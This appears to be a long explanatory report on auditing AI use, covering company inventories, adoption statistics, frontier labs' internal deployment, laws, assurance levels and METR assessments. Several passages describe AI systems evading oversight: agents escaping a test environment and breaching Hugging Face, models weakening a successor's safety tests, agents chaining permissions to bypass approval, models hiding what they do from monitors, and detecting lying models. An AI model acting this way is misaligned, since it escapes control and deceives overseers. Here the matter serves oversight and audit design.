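The last column has no strong entry either. Its weak sources can still support one another if they would fail for different reasons. For example, an employee who lies in an interview may not have cleared the browser history. But fear of punishment can make interviews, surveys and attestations all fail together, so three denials are only slightly stronger evidence than one.

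### Resolving a conflict between two sources

The consultancy's IT department reports that 212 employees contacted an unapproved assistant in September. Department heads, who asked their own teams, report 60 users. The auditor should follow a four-step procedure rather than average these figures or simply trust the more technical one.

**Aligning the definitions and periods** reduces the difference between the two counts from 152 people to 52, before anyone investigates individual cases. The gateway's count of 212 includes 34 people whose connections it blocked and 82 whose laptops produced only background traffic, which leaves 96. The department heads counted 60 users from July to September, but only 44 of them were active in September.

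**Comparing names shows who is missing from each list.** The data protection officer compares the names and finds 32 people on both lists, 64 only in the gateway log, and 12 only on the department heads' list. Comparing only the totals would have hidden the 12, because the larger list would seem to include everyone on the smaller one.

The auditor traces the 12 and finds that nine used private phones, two had the month wrong, and one had used the approved assistant but got its name wrong. The auditor also draws 20 of the other 64 at random and asks each what they did. Of these, 13 used the assistant for work and seven for private matters. One of the 13 had uploaded a client's site survey.

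The PCAOB expects auditors to project what they find in a sample to the items they drew it from. That one case in 20 implies about three among the 64, and the table for 5 percent risk gives an upper limit of 21.7 percent, or about 14 people. The auditor therefore changes the plan and speaks to the remaining 44, of whom 27 turn out to have used an unapproved assistant for work, and to the 41 work users that the department heads had correctly named. One more person admits to uploading a client document.

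The auditor concludes that at least 81 employees used an unapproved assistant for work: 32 who were on both lists, nine who used phones, and 40 whom only the gateway recorded. The true number could be higher because neither source would include someone who used a phone and told nobody. The report should also explain why the original figures were wrong, so that the IT department can filter out background traffic next time.

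If the auditor cannot trace the unmatched items, perhaps because the logs have expired, the report should give both figures and state which explanations remain possible. If the two sources support different conclusions, the auditor should not sign off on the more favorable one.

### Why Census and Ramp figures differ

Statistics on how many US businesses use AI also conflict. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of Census Bureau data by the consultancy Kent Applied, reports that 25.0 percent of US employer businesses used AI in the two weeks to November 1, 2026. Ramp, which handles card and bill payments for businesses, reports 56.8 percent for October in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, by its economist Kharazian (2026).

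The periods nearly match, but the definitions differ. The Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. Ramp counts a business if it paid for an AI product during the month (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). Ramp therefore includes a firm that bought a subscription and never opened it, but misses a firm whose staff use only free assistants.

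The sources also cover different populations. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) describes a yearly sample of about 1.2 million businesses from nearly every industry outside farming, about 200,000 of which are sent a questionnaire every two weeks. Ramp's data cover its own customers, more than 85,000 businesses according to Benaich. Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* presents its results as shares of "U.S. businesses", but acknowledges that its customers are more tech-forward than the typical business.

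Dates also need checking. Benaich gives the Census figure for the period ending May 3 as 19.8 percent, while Kent Applied gives 19.5 percent for May 3 and 19.8 percent for April 19. They probably differ because the Bureau collects answers in the two weeks after the period they describe, and Benaich used the collection date.

The Census Bureau's question about AI use shows how much wording can matter. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked about AI used in "producing goods or services", and for two and a half years its estimates stayed between 3 and 9 percent. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* reports that measured adoption nearly doubled to 18 percent when the Bureau asked about any business function instead. The Bureau's own interviews had found people who answered no although their firms used AI for hiring or accounting. This is an example of nonsampling risk,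 because sending the question to 200,000 businesses could not correct the error.

In October 2026, an executive order led the Bureau to change the question again, this time to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The estimate was 24.6 percent just before the change and 24.2 and 25.0 percent in the next two surveys, so the new name has had no obvious effect so far. Ramp has also revised its method (Ramp, *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*), so neither series is an unbroken record of growth.

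Outsiders can't match the two sources business by business, because neither publishes the names, but they can consider which businesses might appear in only one. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) notes that Ramp's data exclude free tools and AI features built into other software. Ramp concludes from similar omissions that actual adoption is probably higher than its figure. That conclusion is reasonable for Ramp's own customers, but the omissions can't explain the gap between the two sources, because they lower Ramp's figure, which is already the higher one.

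The Census survey could also undercount AI use for other reasons. The person who answers the questionnaire may not know what one team has bought. The survey is voluntary, and businesses that use AI could be less likely to reply than similar businesses that do not, even after the Bureau adjusts for differences in response by state, industry and firm size.

Ramp's customers might also be larger than average, and larger firms use more AI. In Willison's six-survey averages of Census data, up to early October, the share of firms using AI ranges from about 21 percent of those with five to nine employees to 40.7 percent of those with 250 or more. But firm size cannot explain the whole gap, because even if every Ramp customer had at least 250 employees, the expected rate based on the Census data would be about 41 percent, well below Ramp's 56.8 percent.

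Differences in industry probably explain some of the gap between Ramp and the Census survey. In March 2026, Ramp's overall figure was 50.4 percent and the Census survey's was 18.9 percent, a gap of about 31 points. For health care, Ramp reported 36 percent and the Census survey about 21 percent, a gap of about 15 points. A smaller gap within one industry would be expected if Ramp had many customers in industries where AI is common, but this is weak evidence because gaps also tend to be smaller where fewer businesses use AI.

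Counting workers instead of firms changes the figures just as much. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18 percent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32 percent when firms were weighted by number of employees. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the 18 percent with a survey of individuals in which about 41 percent used generative AI for work. *Every AI Adoption Number Is True* (Brown, 2026) adds the Atlanta Fed's figure of about 78 percent, which comes from senior leaders and also weights firms by number of employees.

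The Census figure is the better choice for a statement about all US employers, with a warning that respondents may not know about all the AI in their business. Ramp's figure is better evidence of paid demand among firms like its customers. Neither would help the consultancy's auditor much, because a business counts as an adopter in both series whether one employee uses AI or all 2,000 do.

### Three conclusions the auditor could sign

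The conclusion about the inventory is the firmest, because one confirmed omission is enough to prove a list incomplete.

> The AI inventory dated 30 September 2026 was incomplete. Employees used at least 76 AI tools for work in September, and the inventory omitted 35 of them, which Annex A lists. For each of the 35, we spoke to at least one person who had used it. We estimate that employees used about 24 more tools that we did not identify. This estimate is uncertain and probably too low, because both our searches were more likely to find popular tools.

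The capture–recapture estimate has its own paragraph because the finding that 35 tools are missing from the inventory holds even if management disputes the calculation.

A conclusion about the log can be positive, but it has to name the route that the auditor tested.

> In our opinion, the approved assistant's log was a reliable record of browser sessions on company laptops in September 2026. We ran 60 test sessions of this kind in October, and the log recorded all 60 with the correct user and time. If the log missed 5 percent of such sessions, the chance of it recording all 60 would be less than 5 percent. The configuration history shows no change to logging since 1 September, and the vendor reported no faults. We did not test the phone app or programs that use API keys, and we express no opinion on them.

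The auditor has found two violations involving client documents and cannot see everywhere others might have occurred. Auditors call a conclusion *qualified* when it holds except for a stated problem.

> Two employees each uploaded one client document to an unapproved assistant in September 2026, so the firm's statement that nobody did so is incorrect. Nothing else came to our attention to suggest that employees put client documents into unapproved assistants that month. We did not examine private phones or home computers, so this conclusion covers them only where employees told us about their use. We also interviewed 119 randomly selected employees, and none reported uploading a client document. If at least half of those who had done so would have told us, it is unlikely that 5 percent of the workforce (100 people) did. Nine other employees declined an interview, but their laptops' browser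 histories showed no visits to unapproved assistants.

Management may ask the auditor to shorten this to "95 percent confidence that client documents are safe". The auditor should refuse, because the 95 percent applies only to ruling out a rate of 5 percent, and only if half of the violators would have admitted it. A single uploaded document could still harm a client.

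## What frontier labs say about internal deployment and how each claim could be tested

The engineering consultancy's auditor could compare the firm's account with an outside AI vendor's records. A *frontier lab*, a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, is its own vendor. *Internal deployment* is the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the company has released it publicly. Most of what outsiders know about internal deployment comes from the labs.

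### Why internal use matters

A lab can use a new model for months before the public hears about it. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a public release leads to user complaints, tests by researchers and press coverage, while internal use produces none of these signals.

The same model may also be able to do more harm inside the company. Labs add filters to their public models and train them to refuse harmful requests, but for research, staff sometimes use "helpful-only" versions, which try to comply with any request. An internal agent may also be allowed to read the company's code, write experimental code and start training runs, which no customer's chatbot could do.

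Looser rules for employees are partly justified because the company knows who they are and controls their computers, so it has less reason to fear misuse by strangers. But these safeguards do not help if the model behaves in ways its developers did not intend. If such a model writes code and runs experiments for its successor, it could weaken the successor's safety tests before anyone outside the company has seen either model. A few executives with exclusive use of a far more capable model might also gain commercial or political power without outsiders noticing.

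These arguments are about what could happen and don't establish how often it does. Regulators in other industries don't wait for that evidence. Kwon and Casper note that US nuclear plants have government inspectors on site and that drug companies must submit trial plans before testing begins.

### Why a lab is harder to audit than the broker

The insurance broker's auditor could run the AI vendor's export and compare it with management's copy. But a lab runs the model and writes and stores the logs itself, so comparing two of its records shows only whether they agree, and someone who can edit one may be able to edit both. Some evidence of a lab's computing capacity exists outside the company, but it does not show what anyone asked a model to do.

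According to Kwon and Casper, a lab may also retrain an internal model regularly on its own code, connect it to new tools, and split it into variants for different jobs. Everyone at the broker knows what "the approved assistant" means, but a lab might be running six versions of one model on the same day, two of them without the usual safeguards. An assertion about internal use therefore has to specify the version and its settings, as well as the population, period and unit.

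Agents may account for most of the activity. In the test by Nguyen and colleagues, one request to a coding agent led to 24 prompts. If each of those prompts started another agent that sent 24 of its own, the original request would produce 600 prompts in total. In an interview, the employee who made the request could describe only the first step.

### Claims about which models exist

In 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set an internal goal of having "an automated AI research intern by September of 2026". Now that the date has passed, an auditor could ask which model, if any, OpenAI thinks met the goal, and when staff began using that model.

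The best evidence would be a list of every model that can answer requests, taken from the systems that store and run models. The auditor then checks whether each model on that list appears in the lab's own account. A list from the research teams would be weaker evidence, for the same reason that the broker's AI inventory could not reveal the invoice agent.

A lab's account is most likely to mislead by describing its best-known model accurately and leaving out its other systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this *portfolio blindness* and lists what an audit of a flagship product could miss, including research models, previews for partners, versions adapted for one customer, and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product.

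If a lab claims that its list of internally deployed models is complete, finding one running model that isn't on the list would contradict the claim. But the lab may reply that it counts the model as a variant of a listed one. To avoid that dispute, the auditor and the lab should agree in advance on what makes a version separate, such as any further training, any removal of safeguards, or access to a new tool.

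### Claims about who uses them and for what

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that Claude is "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". This is hard to test because "active role" could mean anything from fixing errors in code that people designed to choosing which experiments to run. An auditor could test narrower claims instead, for example that Claude agents proposed at least a quarter of the training experiments the company ran in June.

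The auditor could test that assertion by drawing 50 experiments from the scheduling system and tracing each one back to the researcher or agent that proposed it. The schedule is a better starting point than the usage log because every experiment needs computing time, whether or not an agent was involved. Interviews would help when a researcher and an agent developed the idea together.

A lab has reason to overstate its AI use to investors, who may like to hear that AI is speeding up research, and to understate it to regulators, who may worry about the same fact. The auditor should therefore compare what the lab tells each audience. If it tells investors that agents run its experiments and tells a regulator that the agents only assist, at least one description is inaccurate.

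Claims that restrict use are easier to disprove. If a lab states that only its safety team uses the helpful-only version of a model, one genuine session from a sales account would contradict that claim. The auditor should also look for agents with access to the model, because a safety researcher's agent may pass it requests from other teams.

### Claims about how much

By January 2026, Amodei had also reported that AI generated about 90 percent of Anthropic's internal code. The same work can produce different percentages, depending on which lines the company counts. Suppose staff at a lab add a million lines of code in June, of which agents wrote 900,000, or 90 percent. If 500,000 of the agents' lines are routine test files, agents wrote 400,000 of the other 500,000 lines, or 80 percent. If staff then delete 300,000 of those 400,000 lines within a month, and none of their own, agents wrote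 100,000 of the 200,000 remaining non-test lines, or 50 percent.

The auditor first needs to know how the company defines the share of code written by AI. If the claim covers all lines added, the auditor could draw 200 lines at random from the code repository and trace each one to an agent's session, a chat or a person. If the true share is 90 percent, a sample of this size will usually contain between 172 and 188 lines that AI wrote. A result of 140 would contradict a claim of 90 percent, provided the auditor could trace the other 60 lines to people. The auditor should separately report any lines whose origin is unclear.

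Even if the 90 percent figure is accurate, it does not measure how much the agents decided for themselves. A programmer may have specified every function in detail, or typed one sentence and accepted the result.

Some claims about quantity concern a company's use of AI on its customers' data. Kwon and Casper quote Elon Musk as writing that the AI model Grok would "literally read every post and watch every video", more than 100 million a day (about 1,160 per second), to choose what each user sees. Musk was making a prediction, so the claim could not be false when he made it. Once the company says the system is running, an auditor could upload 60 videos from ordinary accounts and look for each one in the model's log. A missing video would show that Grok does not watch every video, unless the log is incomplete.

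### Claims about permissions and oversight

Suppose a lab's risk report states that no agent can change training code without a person's approval. The written policy is weak evidence for this. The permission system's settings are better evidence, and testing the system directly is better still. The auditor could ask for a test account, have an agent try to make a harmless change without approval, and see whether the system stops it.

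The auditor should also test combinations of agents. An agent without permission to change the code may be able to send instructions to one that has it. Each agent would pass if tested separately, but together they could bypass the approval. Brundage and colleagues warn more generally that a system can be unsafe even when each of its components is safe.

Settings can also change after the test. Brundage and colleagues define *configuration drift* as changes to a system's instructions, filters or tools that make an earlier finding out of date, even though the model is the same. To test a claim about June, the auditor needs a record of what the settings were in June and how they changed during the month.

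A single change to the training code without prior approval would contradict the claim. Even if every change was approved, the approvals may not amount to oversight. A reviewer who approved 600 changes in an eight-hour shift would have spent an average of 48 seconds on each. The claim would still be literally true, but a reader would probably take "a person's approval" to mean that somebody had read the change.

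### Claims about incidents

A lab can truthfully report no incidents if it defines "incident" narrowly. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes a real case in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The breach did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53, because that law covers only "critical safety incidents", which it defines in terms of death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behavior outside an evaluation. A company could therefore have had this breach and still truthfully reported no critical safety incidents.

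An auditor should ask for the records from which the company selects the incidents it publishes, such as alerts from monitoring software, security tickets and complaints from outsiders. A ticket describing a serious event missing from the published list would contradict a claim that the list is complete. When an agent reaches another organization's systems, that organization may have its own logs. People outside the lab rarely hold such independent evidence of what an internal agent did.

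A low count may also mean that the lab's monitoring is poor. The auditor can test the monitoring much as the broker's auditor tested logs, by staging harmless violations without telling the monitoring team. Suppose the team catches six of 20 staged violations and has reported three real incidents in the same quarter. If real violations are about as easy to notice as staged ones, the true number of incidents is probably closer to ten, and it could be higher if a model tries to hide what it does.

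### What California, New York and the EU require

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. According to Kwon and Casper, the framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Developers must also send the state, every quarter, a confidential summary of their assessments of these risks.

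New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has nearly the same provisions on internal use as California's law. It also requires developers to register and to renew their registration every two years, so the state at least knows which developers the law covers. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. An auditor should check when each duty takes effect before treating it as binding.

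Neither state provides a way to verify the summaries. Regulators receive the company's description of its assessments but not the underlying data. Both laws require developers to review their assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. Labs may therefore disagree about whether 40 researchers using a new model every day counts as extensive use or testing.

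The laws also let each company set its own criteria for when a modified model needs new disclosures. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January and changes every day in February. By March it may be far more capable, although the company considered each change too small to report.

SB 53 partly compensates by protecting whistleblowers and requiring an anonymous reporting channel. But Kwon and Casper describe the protections as applying to employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who finds an unlisted model may not qualify. The RAISE Act has no equivalent protection.

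The EU AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use", which Kwon and Casper read as including internal deployment. The Act has a narrow exemption for scientific research, which they think should not cover using AI to speed up commercial model development. Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) must assess serious risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and report serious incidents.

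The Code's most informative documents are its model reports, which contain detailed evaluation results. Companies must provide these reports when they place a model on the market, so Kwon and Casper conclude that for internal models, regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the company's procedures. They also cite a recital of the AI Act under which a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. If that also applies to model reports, some internal models would need one, but nobody has tested these boundaries yet.

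### Voluntary commitments and the FRONTIER Act

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). Reuters reported in December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know the standards. A company that meets the December deadline will have hired an auditor, and the contract will show what the auditor may examine.

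State lawmakers have also moved toward requiring audits. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* describes independent audits as the main difference between SB 315, a bill passed by the Illinois legislature, and the California and New York laws.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill, would go further. It would require large frontier developers to publish a framework covering, among other things, how they decide whether to use a model internally. An independent auditor would check every year whether the developer followed it. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, apart from payment for the audit.

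This would allow an auditor to test whether a lab carried out its promised review before staff began to use a model. It would not necessarily cover other public statements, such as claims about how much code AI writes, because the audit concerns compliance with the framework. The bill also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it would not cover a model below that threshold, however capable.

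The largest developers would face closer scrutiny. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), each would have to retain a licensed verifier who could access unredacted records at any time. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill's definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control of a model even if no one is hurt, so it might have covered the Hugging Face breach.

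The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in the same areas. Trahan's office says this clause targets laws including SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so it might end the states' quarterly summaries.

The FRONTIER Act is still a proposal. Representative Jay Obernolte and five co-sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In August, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that co-sponsor Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and, following the Hugging Face breach, to add language on containing models. On 17 September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor. In late November, Goyal and colleagues still described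 the federal audit requirements as proposed. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

What an outside audit of a lab can find varies greatly from one audit to another. Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs) to show readers how much an audit's conclusion depends on trusting the company. The example conclusions below apply the levels to internal use.

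| Level | Time and access | A conclusion it could support | What it could miss | When the authors expected it to be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of the model, written statements, some interviews | "The documents we received describe a review before internal use." | Undisclosed models, and any deliberate concealment | Already feasible in January 2026 |
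| AAL-2, moderate | Months; samples of logs, computing records, decision records, interviews across teams | "The company followed its review procedure for this model." | Problems outside the samples, undisclosed training, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Years; all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | "No undisclosed training run exceeded the agreed size." | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion among several parties | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
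| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, inspections at short notice, several independent teams | "No version without safeguards ran undeclared, even allowing for attempts to cheat." | Entirely new methods of evasion | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. At the time of writing, they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, and their timelines for both depend on large investments starting soon. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year.

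Those costs are small for a company that spends billions on AI, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Access is a harder problem, because auditors at the higher levels would see trade secrets whose theft could cost a lab far more than the audit. Some methods also need development. AAL-4, for example, relies on *hardware attestation*, in which chips produce cryptographic evidence of what they have run.

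Several people who wrote the paper work for organizations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which could benefit if labs bought more audits. This is a reason for caution about the paper's recommendations. It is less of a concern for the limits the paper describes, because they make the current work of the writers' profession look weaker.

The level required for each of the five kinds of claim depends mostly on whether the claim is that something happened or that nothing else did. An AAL-2 audit could establish that a named model went through a review, or that reviewers approved a sample of changes. It could not establish that a lab uses no other models, because the auditor would still be assuming that the company is not actively deceiving them. A claim containing "all", "only" or "no" usually needs AAL-3, or AAL-4 if the reader suspects that the company would cheat.

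Despite its name, AAL-1 may fall short of the limited assurance that financial auditors give. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that work at this level would not count as an audit by the standards of some other fields.

### What access, data and computing power add

Labs resist giving auditors deep access, so it is useful to know what auditors would gain from each kind of access. Goyal and colleagues simulated audits to find out. They trained small neural networks, called *probes*, to act as auditors and varied how much of a model's inner workings the probe could see, how many queries or transcripts it had, and how large the probe was. They call probe size "compute", which here represents the auditor's capacity for analysis, not the number of chips the lab owns.

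The most useful resource depended on the task. In the first task, probes estimated how differently a simple model treated two groups of people, on a scale from 0 to 1. For all but the smallest probes, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while seeing inside the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the difference is in the model's answers, so an auditor can measure it by collecting enough of them.

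The second task, *manipulation detection*, more closely resembles what a dishonest lab might do. The auditor sends a query, and the developer secretly returns the model's response to a different one. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small yes-or-no classifiers and chose substitute responses that reversed the original answer with similar confidence. They scored the probes by *AUROC*, the chance that a probe rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1.

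When the probes were given only the yes-or-no answers, their AUROC was about 0.5, no better than chance, regardless of probe size or the number of queries. Either answer could be genuine, so the answer alone carried no sign of manipulation. Adding the model's raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average. Adding the internal layer nearest the output raised it another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. Even with full access, the average was only about 0.69, so many manipulated responses remained hard to distinguish from honest ones. More queries helped once the probes had access to the model's internals, but there was little gain beyond about 100 per model.

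The third task used probes to detect whether large language models were lying. With 100 transcripts and one internal layer, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 they reached with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, they reached 0.98. But the probes had been trained on one type of lie. With the most data and access, their average AUROC fell from 0.99 on that type to 0.67 on new types, and more access made the results worse for some models and types of lie.

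Like the yes-or-no answer in the second task, a quarterly summary of internal use cannot be checked on its own. Suppose a lab reports that 12 percent of its agent sessions used a helpful-only model, when the true figure is 30 percent. Both numbers are plausible, so an auditor who sees only the summary cannot tell which is correct. Forty quarterly summaries would not help if the lab produced them all in the same way. The session log, the permission records and the schedule of computing jobs would be harder to fake, because the lab would have to make them all agree.

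The comparison with usage records is limited because the probes learned from thousands of examples labeled as honest or manipulated, and auditors have no similar collection of falsified usage logs. The probes' poor results on new types of lie suggest that a detector trained on invented falsifications might miss real ones.

The simulated developer also answered every query and revealed the model's true inner workings for the substitute it had used. A real lab could leave a model out of its account, and auditors could not detect the omission from the other models' internals. The lab could also edit several logs so that they agree.

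Finally, an auditor can send a classifier more queries later, but can study past AI use only if the lab recorded it. If a lab did not record which agents had access to its training code in March, for example, more access or analysis will not recover that information. An auditor should therefore ask the lab to preserve all its usage records from the start, and choose which week to examine only after that week has passed. Because the lab could not have predicted the choice, the raw records from that week would probably be more useful than a year of summaries.

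## What outside assessors have seen inside frontier labs

A few outside organizations have examined frontier labs' internal records and models. Most were assessing risk rather than auditing AI use, but to judge the risk from an internal model they had to learn what staff and agents did with it. The labs took part voluntarily, so the terms differ between examinations. An important term is the *redaction right*, a company's contractual power to remove information from an assessor's published report.

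### METR's pilot at four companies

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier AI models. From 16 February to 16 March 2026, it assessed the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw *chain of thought*, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. Each company also supplied non-public information about what these models could do, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its models were improving.

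METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what non-public information METR could disclose. The companies had no right to approve the public report, although earlier agreements had required METR to submit certain reports for approval. The companies received a draft a week before planned publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

A company could also leave the pilot silently at any point before it approved the release of its information, so readers can't tell whether any company besides the four named started and withdrew. If companies with worrying results are more likely to leave, the ones that stay will look safer than frontier labs in general. METR offered this exit partly to protect its working relationships with the companies, and fewer might have joined without it.

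METR mentioned a redaction only when it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledges that this judgment was subjective, and that companies removed some interesting details supporting its key claims without any note in the text. This matters more to readers interested in AI use than to those interested in risk. For example, the number of employees using an unreleased model might not change a conclusion about risk, so a company could remove it without any note in the report.

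With access to a model, METR could test what it could do, but METR depended largely on the company's answers to learn how staff had used it. METR states that it did not design the pilot to provide "robust accountability".

### Reviews of Anthropic's own risk reports

METR has also reviewed reports that Anthropic wrote about its own models, much as an auditor examines the evidence behind management's attestation. In the first such review, METR (2025) examined a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would sabotage the company's work in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR saw the unredacted report, so it could judge the redactions, and it found them justified on balance. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but thought that Anthropic might be overconfident about how reliably it could monitor the models.

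METR's follow-up questions also helped Anthropic notice that its staff had miscommunicated about how its training methods might make the chain of thought harder to monitor.

In May, METR (2026) criticized a section of Anthropic's February risk report. In that section, Anthropic had argued, partly from a survey of employees who used Claude Opus 4.6, that this model and Anthropic's less capable ones carried a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research and development (R&D). METR thought the survey revealed little about the risk because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse and the framing was poor. METR's earlier research had also found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

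Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In a small survey, a mistake like this can change how people interpret the result. If 15 of 16 employees say that a model could not replace a junior researcher and one doesn't answer, reporting that all 16 said no hides the possibility that one disagreed.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of the model. It published two reviews, one of the original report and one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and recommended that readers use the first. Auditors could copy this practice, since a reader who sees only the corrected report would not learn that the company had made the mistake. METR also listed the unpublished material it had received, such as the survey questions, an internal review of the report, and some results from Anthropic's monitoring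 for signs that AI was accelerating research.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is probably the most detailed outside examination so far of how AI use affects a lab's work. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees carried it out between 12 August and 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power for training, headcount and AI usage. The evidence also included employee surveys, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Claude free of charge, mostly to analyze the data.

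Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR, though METR received more access than it had expected. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR saw test scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received access to the models. METR therefore could not rerun a test to check a score.

One of the most useful records was the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees. With these dates, assessors can place models the company never released on the same timeline as the public ones. An auditor of internal use should ask for the dates early and check them against the log of who had permission to use each model.

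METR interviewed researchers because they could explain what the internal figures meant. An auditor can't treat their answers as a sample of the workforce, unlike those from the random interviews at the engineering consultancy.

### How METR arrived at "about twice as fast"

Most of the METR team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were highly uncertain and would not have been surprised if it were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

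The benchmark evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. In METR's main analysis, scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers only possible errors in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of the test questions was distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other developers tune their models more closely to the tests.

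The choice of models also affects the result. Anthropic supplied the scores for its unreleased models, so any model it left out would also be missing from the analysis. There is no sign that Anthropic left one out, but an auditor would want to compare the list of models with the company's record of training runs.

METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, and the evidence is strongest for those with gradable answers. Choosing which experiment to run next is harder to grade, and progress there may be slower. Press reports simplified the finding. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes Anthropic as developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

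METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other factors had played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers disagreed about AI's share. One told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

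AI's contribution is uncertain because it depends on how much the pace rose, which is itself uncertain. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI added 0.8 times the old pace. With the same 80 percent share, AI added 0.24 times the old pace if the pace rose to only 1.3 times its old level, and 1.6 times if it tripled. The highest figure is almost seven times the lowest, even before allowing for any error in the 80 percent.

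Employees' own estimates were much higher. In informal Slack polls in October, employees estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model sped up their own work about twelvefold. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Self-reports of AI use are often inaccurate, and the employees who vote may be the most enthusiastic.

But the polls don't necessarily contradict METR's estimate. Suppose researchers' work takes up 55 percent of the time needed to improve a model, and waiting for training runs takes up the other 45. If the work becomes 12 times faster and the waiting stays the same, the total time falls to 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half. The company would then improve its models about twice as fast, even though every researcher worked 12 times faster.

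### The evidence Anthropic removed

For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so, and to say whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR published its highest-level conclusions freely, but reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

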